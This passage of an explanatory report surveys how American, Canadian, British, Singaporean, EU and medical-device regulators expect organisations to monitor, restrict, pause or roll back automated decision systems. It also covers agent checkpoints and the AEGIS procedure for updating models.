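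The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide that many companies use. Under Manage 2.4 of the framework, an organisation should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It should also assign responsibilities for using these mechanisms and make sure that people understand those responsibilities. The wording covers milder responses than a full stop, because an organisation can supersede a system by letting a person overrule it. NIST gives no thresholds, staffing levels or deadlines, so each organisation has to set its own.

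The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing in health insurance as high-risk uses but does not list claims, so it might not cover the invented insurer's software.

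Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the deployer decides how long a reviewer has for each case. Article 26(2) partly addresses this by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

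Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Under Article 26(5), deployers have a corresponding duty to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk of that kind, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This is a low threshold, well short of proof. A bank that waited ten months for final legal advice, as DEWR nearly did, would have trouble arguing that it had met this duty.

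The Article does not mention milder responses. A bank that moves its credit model from deciding alone to recommending is still using the model, so the authorities could conclude that it has not suspended anything. If the fault affects only one group of applicants, the bank could argue that it has suspended the use that creates the risk. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a bank facing a serious risk would be safer hiding all of the model's output from reviewers. This also prevents the recommendation from influencing them, but the bank then needs people who can decide without it.

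## What do financial regulators expect?

Banks used statistical models to make loan decisions for decades before the EU wrote its AI Act, and their supervisors have separate guidance on what to do when a model goes wrong, a danger they call model risk. Supervisors in the United States, Canada, Britain and Singapore all expect a bank to keep checking a model after approving it. They differ on which events should start a review, what the bank should do next, and whether a bank faces consequences for ignoring the guidance.

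### Thresholds that a bank sets for itself

For 15 years the main American guidance was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew a handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

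Under SR 26-2, a bank monitors whether a model still performs as expected when the bank's products, exposures, activities, clients or markets change, or when its data become less relevant. It also compares the model's predictions with what later happened. If the comparison shows material errors, or "persistent deviations" beyond the bank's own performance thresholds, the model may need repair. The invented insurer similarly acts after a single wrong refusal of urgent treatment, but acts on smaller errors only when enough of them accumulate.

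The agencies let each bank set the thresholds and decide what "persistent" means. Suppose a bank has lent to 10,000 people, and its model predicted that 4% of them (400) would default within a year. If the bank sets its threshold at 25% above the prediction, 500 defaults will breach it. If borrowers default independently, chance alone will rarely take the count above 460, so this threshold would give few false alarms. But if the bank sets the threshold at twice the prediction, it could have 790 defaults and still report no deviation. A director who reads that no model has breached its threshold therefore needs to ask where the threshold is.

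SR 11-7 expected banks to review every model at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval, so the timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. This spares a bank from repeating an expensive test on a simple model that nobody has altered. However, the yearly review gave someone a reason to look for changes that no monitor was measuring.

SR 26-2's list of changes to monitor does not include changes in the law. A bank that took its triggers directly from the guidance would therefore have none for a new law that barred one of its model's inputs. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank may use such software to freeze accounts or refuse applications. If so, it needs to include these programs in its table of decision rules and legal provisions, even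 if its model risk staff never look at them.

### What an overlay leaves unchanged

SR 26-2 suggests several repairs for a model that no longer performs as expected, including overlays (manual adjustments to the model's output), recalibration (resetting the model so that its predictions match recent outcomes) and redevelopment (rebuilding much of the model). Like retraining, these repairs leave the model's authority unchanged.

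Suppose the invented bank refuses loans to anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 8%. Its model predicts an average risk of 4% for self-employed borrowers, but 6% of them default. The bank could apply an overlay that multiplies every self-employed applicant's predicted risk by 1.5. This would raise a predicted risk of 6% to 9%, so the bank would refuse that applicant.

This takes little time and limits the bank's losses at once. But the overlay may affect more applicants than the problem does. If the software is misreading income statements from only one accounting app, the bank will refuse many self-employed people whose statements the software read correctly. Even if the 9% figure is right, 91 of every 100 people with that risk would have repaid.

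The bank could combine the overlay with a small reduction in the model's autonomy. The overlay changes the result only for self-employed applicants whose original prediction was between about 5.3% and 8%, so underwriters could decide those applications until someone finds the cause, while the model continued to decide the rest. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies come closest to recommending this when they discuss a model that a bank urgently needs before validation is finished. They suggest limiting such a model's use or monitoring it more closely. The same controls make sense for a model whose old validation no longer holds.

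Comparing predictions with outcomes also misses creditworthy applicants who were refused, because a bank sees repayments only from people it has lent to. If the model starts misreading payslips and refuses 100 more creditworthy applicants a month, the default rate among the bank's borrowers may not change. To find these mistakes, underwriters have to read a random sample of refused applications, or the bank has to lend to a few people who narrowly missed the cut-off and see how many repay.

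A bank may have little financial reason to look for wrong refusals. SR 26-2 defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences. Suppose a default costs the bank $6,000 and a wrongly refused loan costs it $300 in lost profit. Thresholds based on money would give one default as much weight as 20 wrong refusals, although the refused applicants may have lost the chance to buy a car or keep a business open. The bank should set a separate limit for wrong refusals, as the insurer needs a separate audit of them.

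### Canada's longer list of events

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks. According to its covering letter, firms told OSFI that the 12 months' notice it had originally planned was too short and asked for three years, and OSFI gave them just under 20 months.

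E-23 lists the events that should prompt a review:

- the development of a new model;
- a modification to an existing one, including to the systems that support it;
- a breach of performance, such as a material error, drift or a crossed threshold;
- a significant change in the data, such as a new source or an altered definition;
- the date of a scheduled review.

The second and fourth events do not depend on any fall in performance. If a credit bureau redefines "late payment" from 30 days to 15, a Canadian bank should review its models without waiting for data on defaults. The reviewers must be independent of the developers, and they recommend whether the models should stay in use.

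OSFI also expects firms to define thresholds for breaches and to have contingency plans for a model that deteriorates, fails or becomes unavailable, with a procedure for escalating the problem. E-23 does not prescribe what the plan should contain. The invented bank could plan to send refusals to underwriters after a first breach and to return to the previous model after a second, and it could name the person who gives the order.

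When a firm assesses a model's risk, it can consider how autonomous the model is and how it affects customers. The assessment determines how often the firm reviews the model and who has to approve it. A bank that lets a model make decisions alone, after years of using it only for suggestions, should therefore expect to test it more thoroughly, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

E-23 also covers models that change themselves. Firms should have processes for "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model adjusts its own settings, and should decide for themselves when such a model has materially changed. Suppose a bank's credit model retrains every night, and each update alters the result for 0.1% of applicants. No single update will look material, but after 200 nights up to 20% of results could differ from those of the version the bank approved. To detect this drift, the bank should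 compare the current model with the approved version rather than with the previous night's.

E-23 lists regulatory change as a possible reason to retire a model, but not as an event that should prompt a review. A Canadian firm should add it to its own review triggers, because a legal change can call for more human involvement without requiring the firm to scrap the model. E-23 also lists too many staff overrides as a possible reason to retire a model. OSFI expects firms to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback.

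### Britain and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. One of its five principles deals with what to do when models underperform. Banks should have procedures for adjusting a model's results and for independently reviewing those adjustments. If validation finds serious errors in a model or the model breaches its performance thresholds, banks should also consider restricting its use, for example by barring it from some purposes.

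That last measure is a partial pull-back. SS1/23's definition of a model includes models with qualitative outputs, whereas SR 26-2's covers only those that produce "quantitative estimates". The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of the statement to complex rule-based software that has a material effect on business decisions. A British bank therefore has less justification for leaving such software unmonitored.

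The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued the newest of these texts, its guidelines on AI, on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and start in two stages, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Institutions should meet the expectations in sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and those in sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, the first stage covers oversight and systems for managing risk, and the second covers staff, technology and controls over the life of an AI system.

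The order makes sense because a bank must list its systems before it can monitor them. But the controls most relevant to reducing a system's autonomy come last. An institution that already lets software refuse loans has two years before MAS expects it to have those controls, and its applicants need faults to be noticed sooner.

Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the draft that MAS published in November 2025. Institutions would assess each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, including how much autonomy it has and how closely people oversee it. The people who monitor a system would need the skills and authority to do so. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, the draft also emphasised continuing monitoring and incident response arrangements, because an AI system's performance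 can change over time.

In March 2026 MAS published a handbook on putting such principles into practice, developed with help from a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Hogan Lovells reports that it contains 17 recommendations, each with suggested actions. The handbook covers a system's life from first proposal to retirement, so a bank can start on its controls without waiting for 2028.

### Does it matter that the guidance is not binding?

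The American agencies go furthest in limiting the force of their text, writing that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that supervisors may still act against breaches of the law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

An examiner who finds that a bank ignored a persistent deviation therefore cannot object merely because the bank departed from SR 26-2. The examiner has to show that the bank's conduct was unlawful or unsafe, which is easier once losses have appeared. Supporters of this approach can reply that the old guidance encouraged banks to produce paperwork for models that hardly mattered. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model annually. The supporters may be right about the paperwork, but regulators could have removed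 the threat of criticism for trivial models and kept it for important ones.

OSFI words E-23 as expectations rather than law, but firms should be able to show that they have the structure and staff to meet them. OSFI also refused several requests to relax the text. The Singapore draft and handbook were also non-binding, but Hogan Lovells thought they made MAS more likely to examine firms' management of AI during routine inspections. A bank that expects an inspector to ask for its breach reports has a practical reason to write them, even if the guidance is not binding.

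| | What prompts a review | What should follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Material errors or persistent deviations; changes in products, clients, data or markets | The bank considers an overlay, recalibration or redevelopment | No criticism for departing from it, but unsafe or unlawful practices can bring action |
| Canada, from May 2027 | New or modified models, breached thresholds, significant data changes, scheduled dates | Independent review and a decision on approval, with contingency plans for deterioration | Supervisory expectations |
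| Britain | Serious errors found in validation, or breached thresholds | Adjustments to results, or restrictions on the model's use | Supervisory expectations |
| Singapore, from October 2027 | In the draft, problems found by monitoring, and incidents | In the draft, incident response | Supervisory expectations |

A bank that works in several countries could combine the best parts of these texts. Canada's has the most useful list of events, and Britain's gives the clearest support for restricting a model.

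### AI agents

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or AI agents. An agent at a bank might collect a borrower's documents, check their income, decide on the loan and write to them with the result. The agencies describe both technologies as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. In April 2026 the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Any guidance based on the industry's answers would come later.

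Regulators have a reason to wait, because detailed guidance on a fast-changing technology can soon be out of date. But waiting leaves American banks with 12 pages of principles for traditional credit models and almost nothing for agents that can do far more on their own.

The boundary is also awkward when an agent supplies data to a traditional model. Suppose an agent reads payslips and passes each applicant's income to a traditional credit model. If the agent counts a one-off bonus as regular salary, the credit model will approve people who cannot afford the loan. The guidance covers the credit model, which is working as intended, but not the agent that made the mistake. The bank can still catch the error by monitoring the quality of the credit model's inputs, which SR 26-2 covers.

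When firms asked Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) how its expectations for generative AI differed from those for older models, it answered that the principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. A firm can still give a low risk rating to a tool that drafts marketing emails and a high one to an agent that refuses loans.

Singapore's guidelines also apply to generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. Tan reports that MAS will consult firms again in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms also proposed a framework of safeguards for agents. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that verify and record each proposed action before an agent takes it, to keep the agent within set mandates and risk limits.

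This kind of checkpoint works even if no one understands the agent's reasoning. If an agent is allowed to pay invoices of up to $5,000, the checkpoint will block a payment of $50,000. But it will let through a $4,000 payment to the wrong supplier unless it also checks the payee. The bank can also quickly reduce the agent's autonomy by lowering the limit to zero, so that a person has to approve every payment.

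### When a supplier changes the model

Most banks run their agents on a supplier's large language model, which they access over the internet. The supplier may replace the model with a newer version under the same name. The bank's own software and instructions stay the same, so its records may show no change, even though the system is now making decisions with a model that nobody at the bank has tested.

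A small change matters more for an agent than for a model that makes one prediction. Suppose a task takes ten steps and each has a 99.5% chance of being right. If errors in the steps are independent, the agent completes about 95% of tasks correctly. If an update lowers each step's chance to 99%, the agent completes only about 90% correctly, so the share of failed tasks roughly doubles. An update that improves the model on average can still increase failures at one bank, for example by changing how the model reads dates or how readily it requests help.

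Firms asked OSFI for a grace period so that they could use suppliers' updates before validating them, but OSFI refused. Firms may instead adopt an exceptions policy that lets them use an unvalidated model for "limited and specific applications". A bank could therefore let an updated agent draft replies to customers while it tests the agent's loan decisions. OSFI also made no allowance for suppliers that refuse to share documents, so a bank that cannot get enough information may have to choose a different supplier.

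SR 26-2 applies the same principles to models a bank buys as to those it develops, unless they are generative or agentic. The Federal Reserve and other agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code and data, and recommend monitoring the model's results. In Singapore, institutions remain accountable for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

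The Singapore draft was more practical. Mondaq reports that it proposed that institutions test a supplier's AI on their own data, and test further if the supplier disclosed too little. It also suggested contract terms giving the institution the right to audit the supplier and requiring the supplier to give notice when it introduces AI. A bank whose supplier already uses AI also needs a term requiring notice before the supplier changes the model.

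The safest arrangement is to fix the version in the contract, so that nothing changes until the bank has tested the replacement. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, and a fixed version may miss security improvements. The bank also needs a way to check whether the supplier has kept its promise.

One method is to send the system the same 500 old applications every morning and compare its decisions with those it made when the bank approved it. If the system always gives the same answer to the same request, any difference reveals a change. An update that alters a proportion $p$ of decisions will change at least one of the 500 with probability

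$$1 - (1-p)^{500}$$

If the update alters 1% of decisions, the test has a 99% chance of revealing it on the first morning. If it alters only 0.1%, the chance is 39%, and repeating the test the next day will help only if the bank uses different applications.

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so a few decisions may differ from the recorded ones even without an update. The bank then needs a control chart like the insurer's to tell an update from ordinary variation.

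When the test shows an unannounced change, the bank can have a person approve each of the system's decisions until enough of them have been correct, much as the insurer does with a new broker. OSFI expects firms to track version updates as part of monitoring and to record each model's version in an inventory, so a bank that follows E-23 will at least know which of its systems depend on the supplier.

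### Trading systems that have to stop at once

The guidance on models assumes that a bank has time to investigate, and for most loans it does. If the invented bank decides 500 applications in an eight-hour day, it will decide about 47 in 45 minutes, and underwriters can review them all before the money goes out. Firms that trade securities have much less time to catch errors.

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in an order of October 2013:

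1. Knight wrote new code for the system that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function. That function was still on the eighth server, although Knight had stopped using it years before.
3. When trading opened, 212 customer orders reached that server. The old function kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer tell when it had bought or sold enough.
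4. Knight's staff could not find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old function too.

By the time Knight's staff stopped the system, it had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. They had increased the damage by returning to an earlier version without knowing which version was at fault, although reverting is often a sensible response to a bad update. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on the emails because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

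The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under a 2017 regulation that supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, they must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Compliance staff must always have access to this function or be able to reach someone who does. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them.

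The same regulation requires a trading system to switch itself off after an algorithm has made a set number of repeated trades, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This limit might have helped Knight more than the power to cancel orders, because the market was filling many of Knight's orders almost at once, and a firm cannot cancel a completed trade.

The American approach relies more on blocking bad orders in advance. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above set credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule does not require an emergency button. The rule was already in force when Knight's system failed, and the SEC fined the company $12 million for breaking it. The American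 and European trading rules are both binding, unlike SR 26-2.

An agent that moves money or changes customers' accounts can act at a speed closer to a trading system's than an underwriter's, so the invented bank could copy the limit on repeated actions. If an agent normally lowers 300 credit limits a day, the bank could have it stop automatically at 600 and require a named employee to restart it. Staff would also need a list of the agent's unfinished tasks. If the agent had closed a customer's old account but not yet opened the new one, for example, the customer would have no account to receive their salary.

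## What do medical device regulators expect?

A company that sells software for reading scans often needs a regulator's permission before it changes the product, even to repair it. A hospital needs no permission to stop using the software, so it can do so long before the company can release a repair. A bank, by contrast, can add an overlay to its credit model the same day it finds that the model underestimates risk.

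### Why a pause is faster than a repair

By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *AEGIS*, 2026). A manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again if it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For the highest-risk devices, this duty covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

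Retraining can easily meet this test, because it changes the model's output for some patients and can make performance worse for one group even when average performance improves. Manufacturers therefore usually lock their models, which means the models don't learn from new patient data during use.

When a locked model's performance falls, the manufacturer has to find the cause, collect and label new cases, retrain the model, test it and, in many cases, wait for the FDA to review the change. A hospital can act sooner because it can limit how it uses the software without altering the product. It can pause the software, as Michigan's did with its sepsis alerts, or take a smaller step, such as having a radiologist read every scan that the software would have cleared alone.

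A hospital may not be able to make even a simple fix itself. The researchers in the London breast-screening trial could raise their system's cut-off after two weeks, but a hospital with a commercial product can do so only if the manufacturer has provided that setting. Otherwise the manufacturer has to make the change, and it might well have to apply to the regulator again because the cut-off determines how many cancers the software misses.

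### A plan for future changes

Since December 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan for the FDA to review along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises both the plan and the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Like the FDA's December 2024 version, it recommends a plan with three parts. The December text explains them as follows:

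1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same change.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
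3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

In a hypothetical example from the FDA, software warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, and promises that its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) will stay within a set margin of the original. If the retrained model meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it. But if the new model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without applying again, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

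A plan can also cover new makes of scanner, or patient groups on which the manufacturer previously had too little data. It can allow different changes at different hospitals if it describes the local conditions that justify them. A manufacturer of breast-screening software could therefore plan a separate cut-off for each make of machine. But the device must keep its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn software that advises radiologists into software that replaces them.

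The manufacturer can list only the changes it foresees. It can plan to retrain the system whenever the incoming data drift, but hospitals will still need to reduce the system's autonomy in emergencies that nobody planned for.

The guidance is not legally binding, but an authorised plan is. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under American law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The August version also covers labelling and when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Hospitals should read those labels, because an authorised update can change a device's performance or the inputs it needs.

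### When a change fails its test

The manufacturer must keep the test cases away from the people who train the model, and these cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it only with the previous version could hide a series of small drops in performance, as with the bank's model that retrained every night.

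The plan should also explain how newer cases will supplement or replace older ones, so that the test reflects current patients and machines.

If the new version misses its targets, the manufacturer looks for the cause. It may repeat the test if the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as loading the wrong files. Otherwise, it must record the failure and cannot release the change.

This protects patients from a bad update, but the old version stays in use. If the manufacturer was retraining the model because its performance had fallen, patients are still exposed to the original fault. In the December text, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version. The FDA gives no numerical threshold at which a hospital or manufacturer should stop using a device.

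### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the European Union, the main law is the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence from real use and reassessing whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks. The American process relies more on comparing a device with one already on the market. The European approach is better suited to detecting gradual decline, because a device can remain as good as its predecessor while both get worse for today's patients.

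Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, changes that a manufacturer has determined in advance and recorded in its technical documentation do not require a new conformity assessment, the check that a product must pass before sale. This resembles the American plan, but it exempts manufacturers only from reassessment under the AI Act. Afdideh and colleagues point out that manufacturers must satisfy both the AI Act and EU medical device law, and that Europe does not yet have an equivalent of the American plan for medical devices. It is unclear which changes count as a "substantial modification" that requires reassessment.

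A company could therefore write one plan for both markets, release the update in the United States, and still need a European assessment before releasing it in Europe. Hospitals in the two markets could run different versions for months. The AI Act's duties for medical devices do not start until 2 August 2028, so European regulators have time to clarify the rules.

### Gradual decline is not an adverse event

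Regulators also rely on reports of harm. The FDA keeps a database called MAUDE of adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions. In a 2025 review that Afdideh and colleagues summarise, Babic and colleagues examined 943 adverse events from 2010 to 2023 involving 823 AI devices. They judged this kind of surveillance insufficient to assess whether the devices were safe and effective. One reason is that changes in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, "do not constitute an adverse event".

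Suppose software for reading chest X-rays used to find 90 of every 100 lung cancers and now finds 85. Missed cancers have risen by half, from 10 to 15. Doctors already knew that the software missed one cancer in ten, so no single miss looks like a malfunction. The decline appears only when someone counts many cases together, and a database of single incidents does not provide that count.

The 943 events amount to little more than one per device over 14 years, which is weak evidence that the devices were working well. Babic and colleagues recommended that manufacturers report quarterly on device performance, including changes in the data and results for different patient groups.

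The FDA's guidance on change plans partly addresses this by suggesting that manufacturers consider how they will monitor performance in real use, detect a decline in one group of patients, and track wrong diagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events. However, these are questions to consider when writing a plan, and a manufacturer that never intends to update its model has no reason to write one. Its patients may need the monitoring most, because a model that is never updated cannot adapt to changes in hospitals.

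### AEGIS, a procedure with explicit thresholds

Afdideh and colleagues argue that neither American nor European regulators specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version. Their proposal, AEGIS, is a procedure that manufacturers could use to make these decisions. It works in rounds:

1. A new batch of patient records arrives, and experts confirm the diagnoses.
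2. The software tests the model now in use on this batch.
3. It adds the batch to the training data and trains a new model.
4. It tests the new model on a fixed set of patients whose records it never uses for training.
5. It issues one decision about the new model and, separately, an alarm if the model in use seems to be at risk.

Under a change plan, a failed update leaves the old model running, even if it is no longer safe. AEGIS addresses this weakness with a separate alarm, so it can report both that the new model is not good enough and that the old one is no longer safe.

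The researchers tried the procedure on public intensive-care records, using a simple model that identifies patients with sepsis. They set aside 4,067 patients from one hospital as the fixed test set. The first model found 72.3% of the sepsis cases among them, and this sensitivity became the permanent reference. The model used measurements from each patient's whole stay, not all of which would be available for an early warning, so a hospital could not expect early warnings to be as accurate.

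AEGIS checks the new model against these rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

| Decision | Main rules in the sepsis test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65 | The manufacturer does not release the model |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the reference, or specificity is below 0.60 | People examine the model before any release |
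| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or there are concerns about fairness or explanations | The manufacturer releases the model and monitors it more closely |
| Approve | None of these applies | The manufacturer releases the model |

Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag. The alarm for the model in use sounds if the model's sensitivity on the new batch is below 0.65, if the model does clearly worse on that batch than on the fixed test set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

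All these numbers are illustrative, and Afdideh and colleagues say that a real product would need thresholds based on a formal study of its hazards. Still, their reason for choosing 0.65 is worth copying. Published reviews found roughly that sensitivity for the simple scoring systems hospitals already use, so a model that falls below it would find fewer cases than the hospital's likely fallback.

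To measure changes in the inputs, AEGIS compares the spread of values for each of 34 measurements with the spread in earlier data. The drift score is

$$S_D = \frac{\text{number of inputs that have shifted}}{34}$$

An input counts as shifted if a statistical test finds a difference too large to attribute to chance. The test is stricter than usual because, with 34 comparisons, a few would otherwise look significant by chance.

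### Four rounds of the sepsis test

In the first rounds the data all came from the same hospital, the drift score stayed at zero, and AEGIS approved every model. The researchers then designed batches to produce particular decisions:

| Round | New batch | Sensitivity of new model | Drift score | Decision | Alarm for model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half the patients came from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
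| 7 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients, with all 34 inputs heavily distorted | 0.697 | 1 | Approve | Yes |
| 10 | 25,000 patients, with noisy inputs and many false diagnoses | 0.428 | 1 | Reject | Yes |

In round 6, 14 of the 34 inputs had shifted, enough to require closer monitoring. The new model found more sepsis than the previous one but also raised more false alarms. The specificity rules are too loose to detect this increase. By round 9, which AEGIS approved outright, the model was wrongly flagging 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% at the start. The minimum specificity of 0.60 would allow 40%. A hospital whose nurses have to answer the alerts would need a much stricter limit.

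The model in round 7 was well above the safety floor, but its sensitivity had fallen 0.021 below the reference because its training data still included the second hospital's patients. A rule with only a floor would have approved it. The decision was close, however, and when the researchers repeated it on 1,000 random resamples of the patients, they got the same answer only 59% of the time. It is sensible to have people review such a model, since the measurements alone are not enough to decide.

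The approval in round 8 is harder to defend. AEGIS approved a new model whose sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference, a larger fall than in round 7. Afdideh and colleagues report that without the alarm, the procedure would have sent this model to clinical review, so the alarm appears to suspend the comparison with the reference. They argue that the case for replacing the model in use becomes stronger when that model is at risk.

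That argument depends on the new model coping better with the unusual patients. AEGIS approved the model for its results on the fixed test set, which contained no such patients, so a manufacturer could replace a model that fails on the new data with another that fails in the same way. It would be safer to test both models on the new batch and, if neither works, to have clinicians assess those patients without the software.

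In round 10 the researchers deliberately mislabelled most sepsis patients in the batch as "no sepsis" and many of the patients without sepsis as "sepsis". The new model then missed more than half of the real cases in the fixed test set. AEGIS rejected it and also raised an alarm for the model in use, which had done badly on the same batch. This is the most serious result, because the manufacturer has no good model to offer. The hospital needs a fallback, since the alarm does not switch off the model in use.

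The alarm in round 10 also doesn't show whether the model or the records are at fault. If the diagnoses in a batch are wrong, a model that gives the right answers will seem to be wrong. Staff should therefore check the records during the pull-back, before anyone retrains the model. In this experiment, AEGIS added every batch to the training data regardless of the decision, so after round 10 more than half of the training records were corrupt.

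The model's AUROC, a common performance measure, fell only slightly despite this failure, from 0.922 at the start to 0.912 in round 10, so the model could still rank patients by risk almost as well as before. But its cut-off had become far too high, the reverse of the problem in the London breast-screening trial. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have seen a small drop while the model missed most of the hospital's sepsis patients.

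### Telling two hospitals apart

The researchers built those batches to trigger certain decisions, so the results show only that the rules work as written, not that they would catch a real problem. In a separate test on unaltered data, Afdideh and colleagues drew 100 batches of each size from both the first and second hospitals and checked whether the drift score could distinguish one hospital's batches from the other's.

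| Patients in batch | AUROC | Average drift score, second hospital | Second-hospital batches scoring at least 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.538 | 100% |

With batches of 100 patients, the second hospital's batches always scored higher than the first's, so the AUROC was perfect. But none reached 0.30, the AEGIS threshold for closer monitoring. An intensive-care unit that admits eight patients a day would take about two months to collect the 500 it needs. Smaller units could use a lower threshold or combine several batches.

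None of the 100 batches from the first hospital reached 0.30, so none raised a false alarm. By the rule of three, this suggests a false-alarm rate of at most about 3%, but that limit is less certain than the rule implies because the researchers drew the batches repeatedly from the same patients.

The average drift score rises down the table, even though the difference between the hospitals stays the same, because larger batches make small differences easier to detect. A drift score therefore means little without the batch size, and a manufacturer that sets a threshold in its plan should also set the number of patients per batch.

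The sepsis rules also leave a gap. AEGIS requires closer monitoring if 11 to 23 inputs have shifted and triggers an alarm if 31 or more have. If 24 to 30 have shifted, it does neither, provided the models still perform well. Afdideh and colleagues left this gap on purpose, to stop the procedure from switching back and forth between the two responses. But a hospital would have good reason to want at least as much monitoring when 25 inputs have shifted as when 14 have.

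Like other checks on inputs, the score cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as the one COVID-19 caused between fever and bacterial sepsis. It is also calculated for each input separately, so it does not change if high heart rates and low blood pressures occur together in more patients while each stays as common as before. AEGIS can detect such changes only indirectly, when the model in use makes more mistakes on new batches, and identifying those mistakes requires confirmed diagnoses.

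### Small losses that add up

AEGIS's other trial, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, used real differences between groups of patients. The researchers began with scans taken after treatment and later added scans taken before surgery. They scored each model by how closely its outlines matched those of experts, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A model trained on all the post-treatment scans outside the test set scored 0.726, which became the reference.

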